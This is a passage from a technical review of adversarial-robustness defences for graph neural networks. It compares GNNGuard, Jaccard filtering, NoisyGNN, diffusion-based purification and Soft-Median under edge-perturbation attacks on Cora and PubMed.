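After a DICE attack on Cora, random edge deletion lowered GNNGuard's accuracy from 77.6% to 73.6%, while the GCN's fell only from 82.0% to 80.6%. Even on clean Cora, using GNNGuard lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, so its filter probably removes useful edges, and random deletion has already left fewer of them. The study's conclusion that robust networks keep or improve their protection after edge deletion therefore holds better on PubMed than on Cora.

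Deleting susceptible nodes, as SHERD does, could cause the same problem by leaving fewer true neighbours for a median or similarity filter to use.

### Adding noise or cleaning twice

In *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024) combined their noise-adding defence, NoisyGNN, with Jaccard filtering and with GNNGuard. They tested these combinations with both a GCN and a GIN, on graphs where Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. Adding noise raised accuracy in all ten combinations, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. On Cora, for example, the accuracy of a GCN with Jaccard filtering rose from 66.7% to 69.6%.

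The comparison does not include noise alone at that budget, so it is unclear whether the combinations outperform both of the defenses they combine. Adding noise takes little compute. Training on PubMed took 2.4 seconds for a GCN with noise, compared with 12 for GCN-Jaccard and 731 for GNNGuard. Ennadir and colleagues left RGCN out of the combinations because it changes the architecture too much for their method to apply directly.

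Cleaning a graph twice can also bring a small gain. *RGDM* reports that, in one test, purifying the attacked graph with a diffusion model before running Pro-GNN raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.0%. Pro-GNN already learns a cleaner graph as it trains, so much of the first cleaning may have been redundant. Adding synthetic links as well as purifying the graph raised accuracy to 72.9%.

Neither the TopFeaRe experiments nor the graph-reduction study used an attack designed to defeat both defences together. Such an attack could be especially effective if both defences use the same criterion. TopFeaRe and GNNGuard both tend to delete edges between nodes with dissimilar features, so a false neighbour with similar features could get past both. A median would still limit that neighbour's influence as long as true neighbours outnumbered false ones. Soft-Median is therefore a more promising defence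 to combine with TopFeaRe, but Fan and colleagues did not test that combination.
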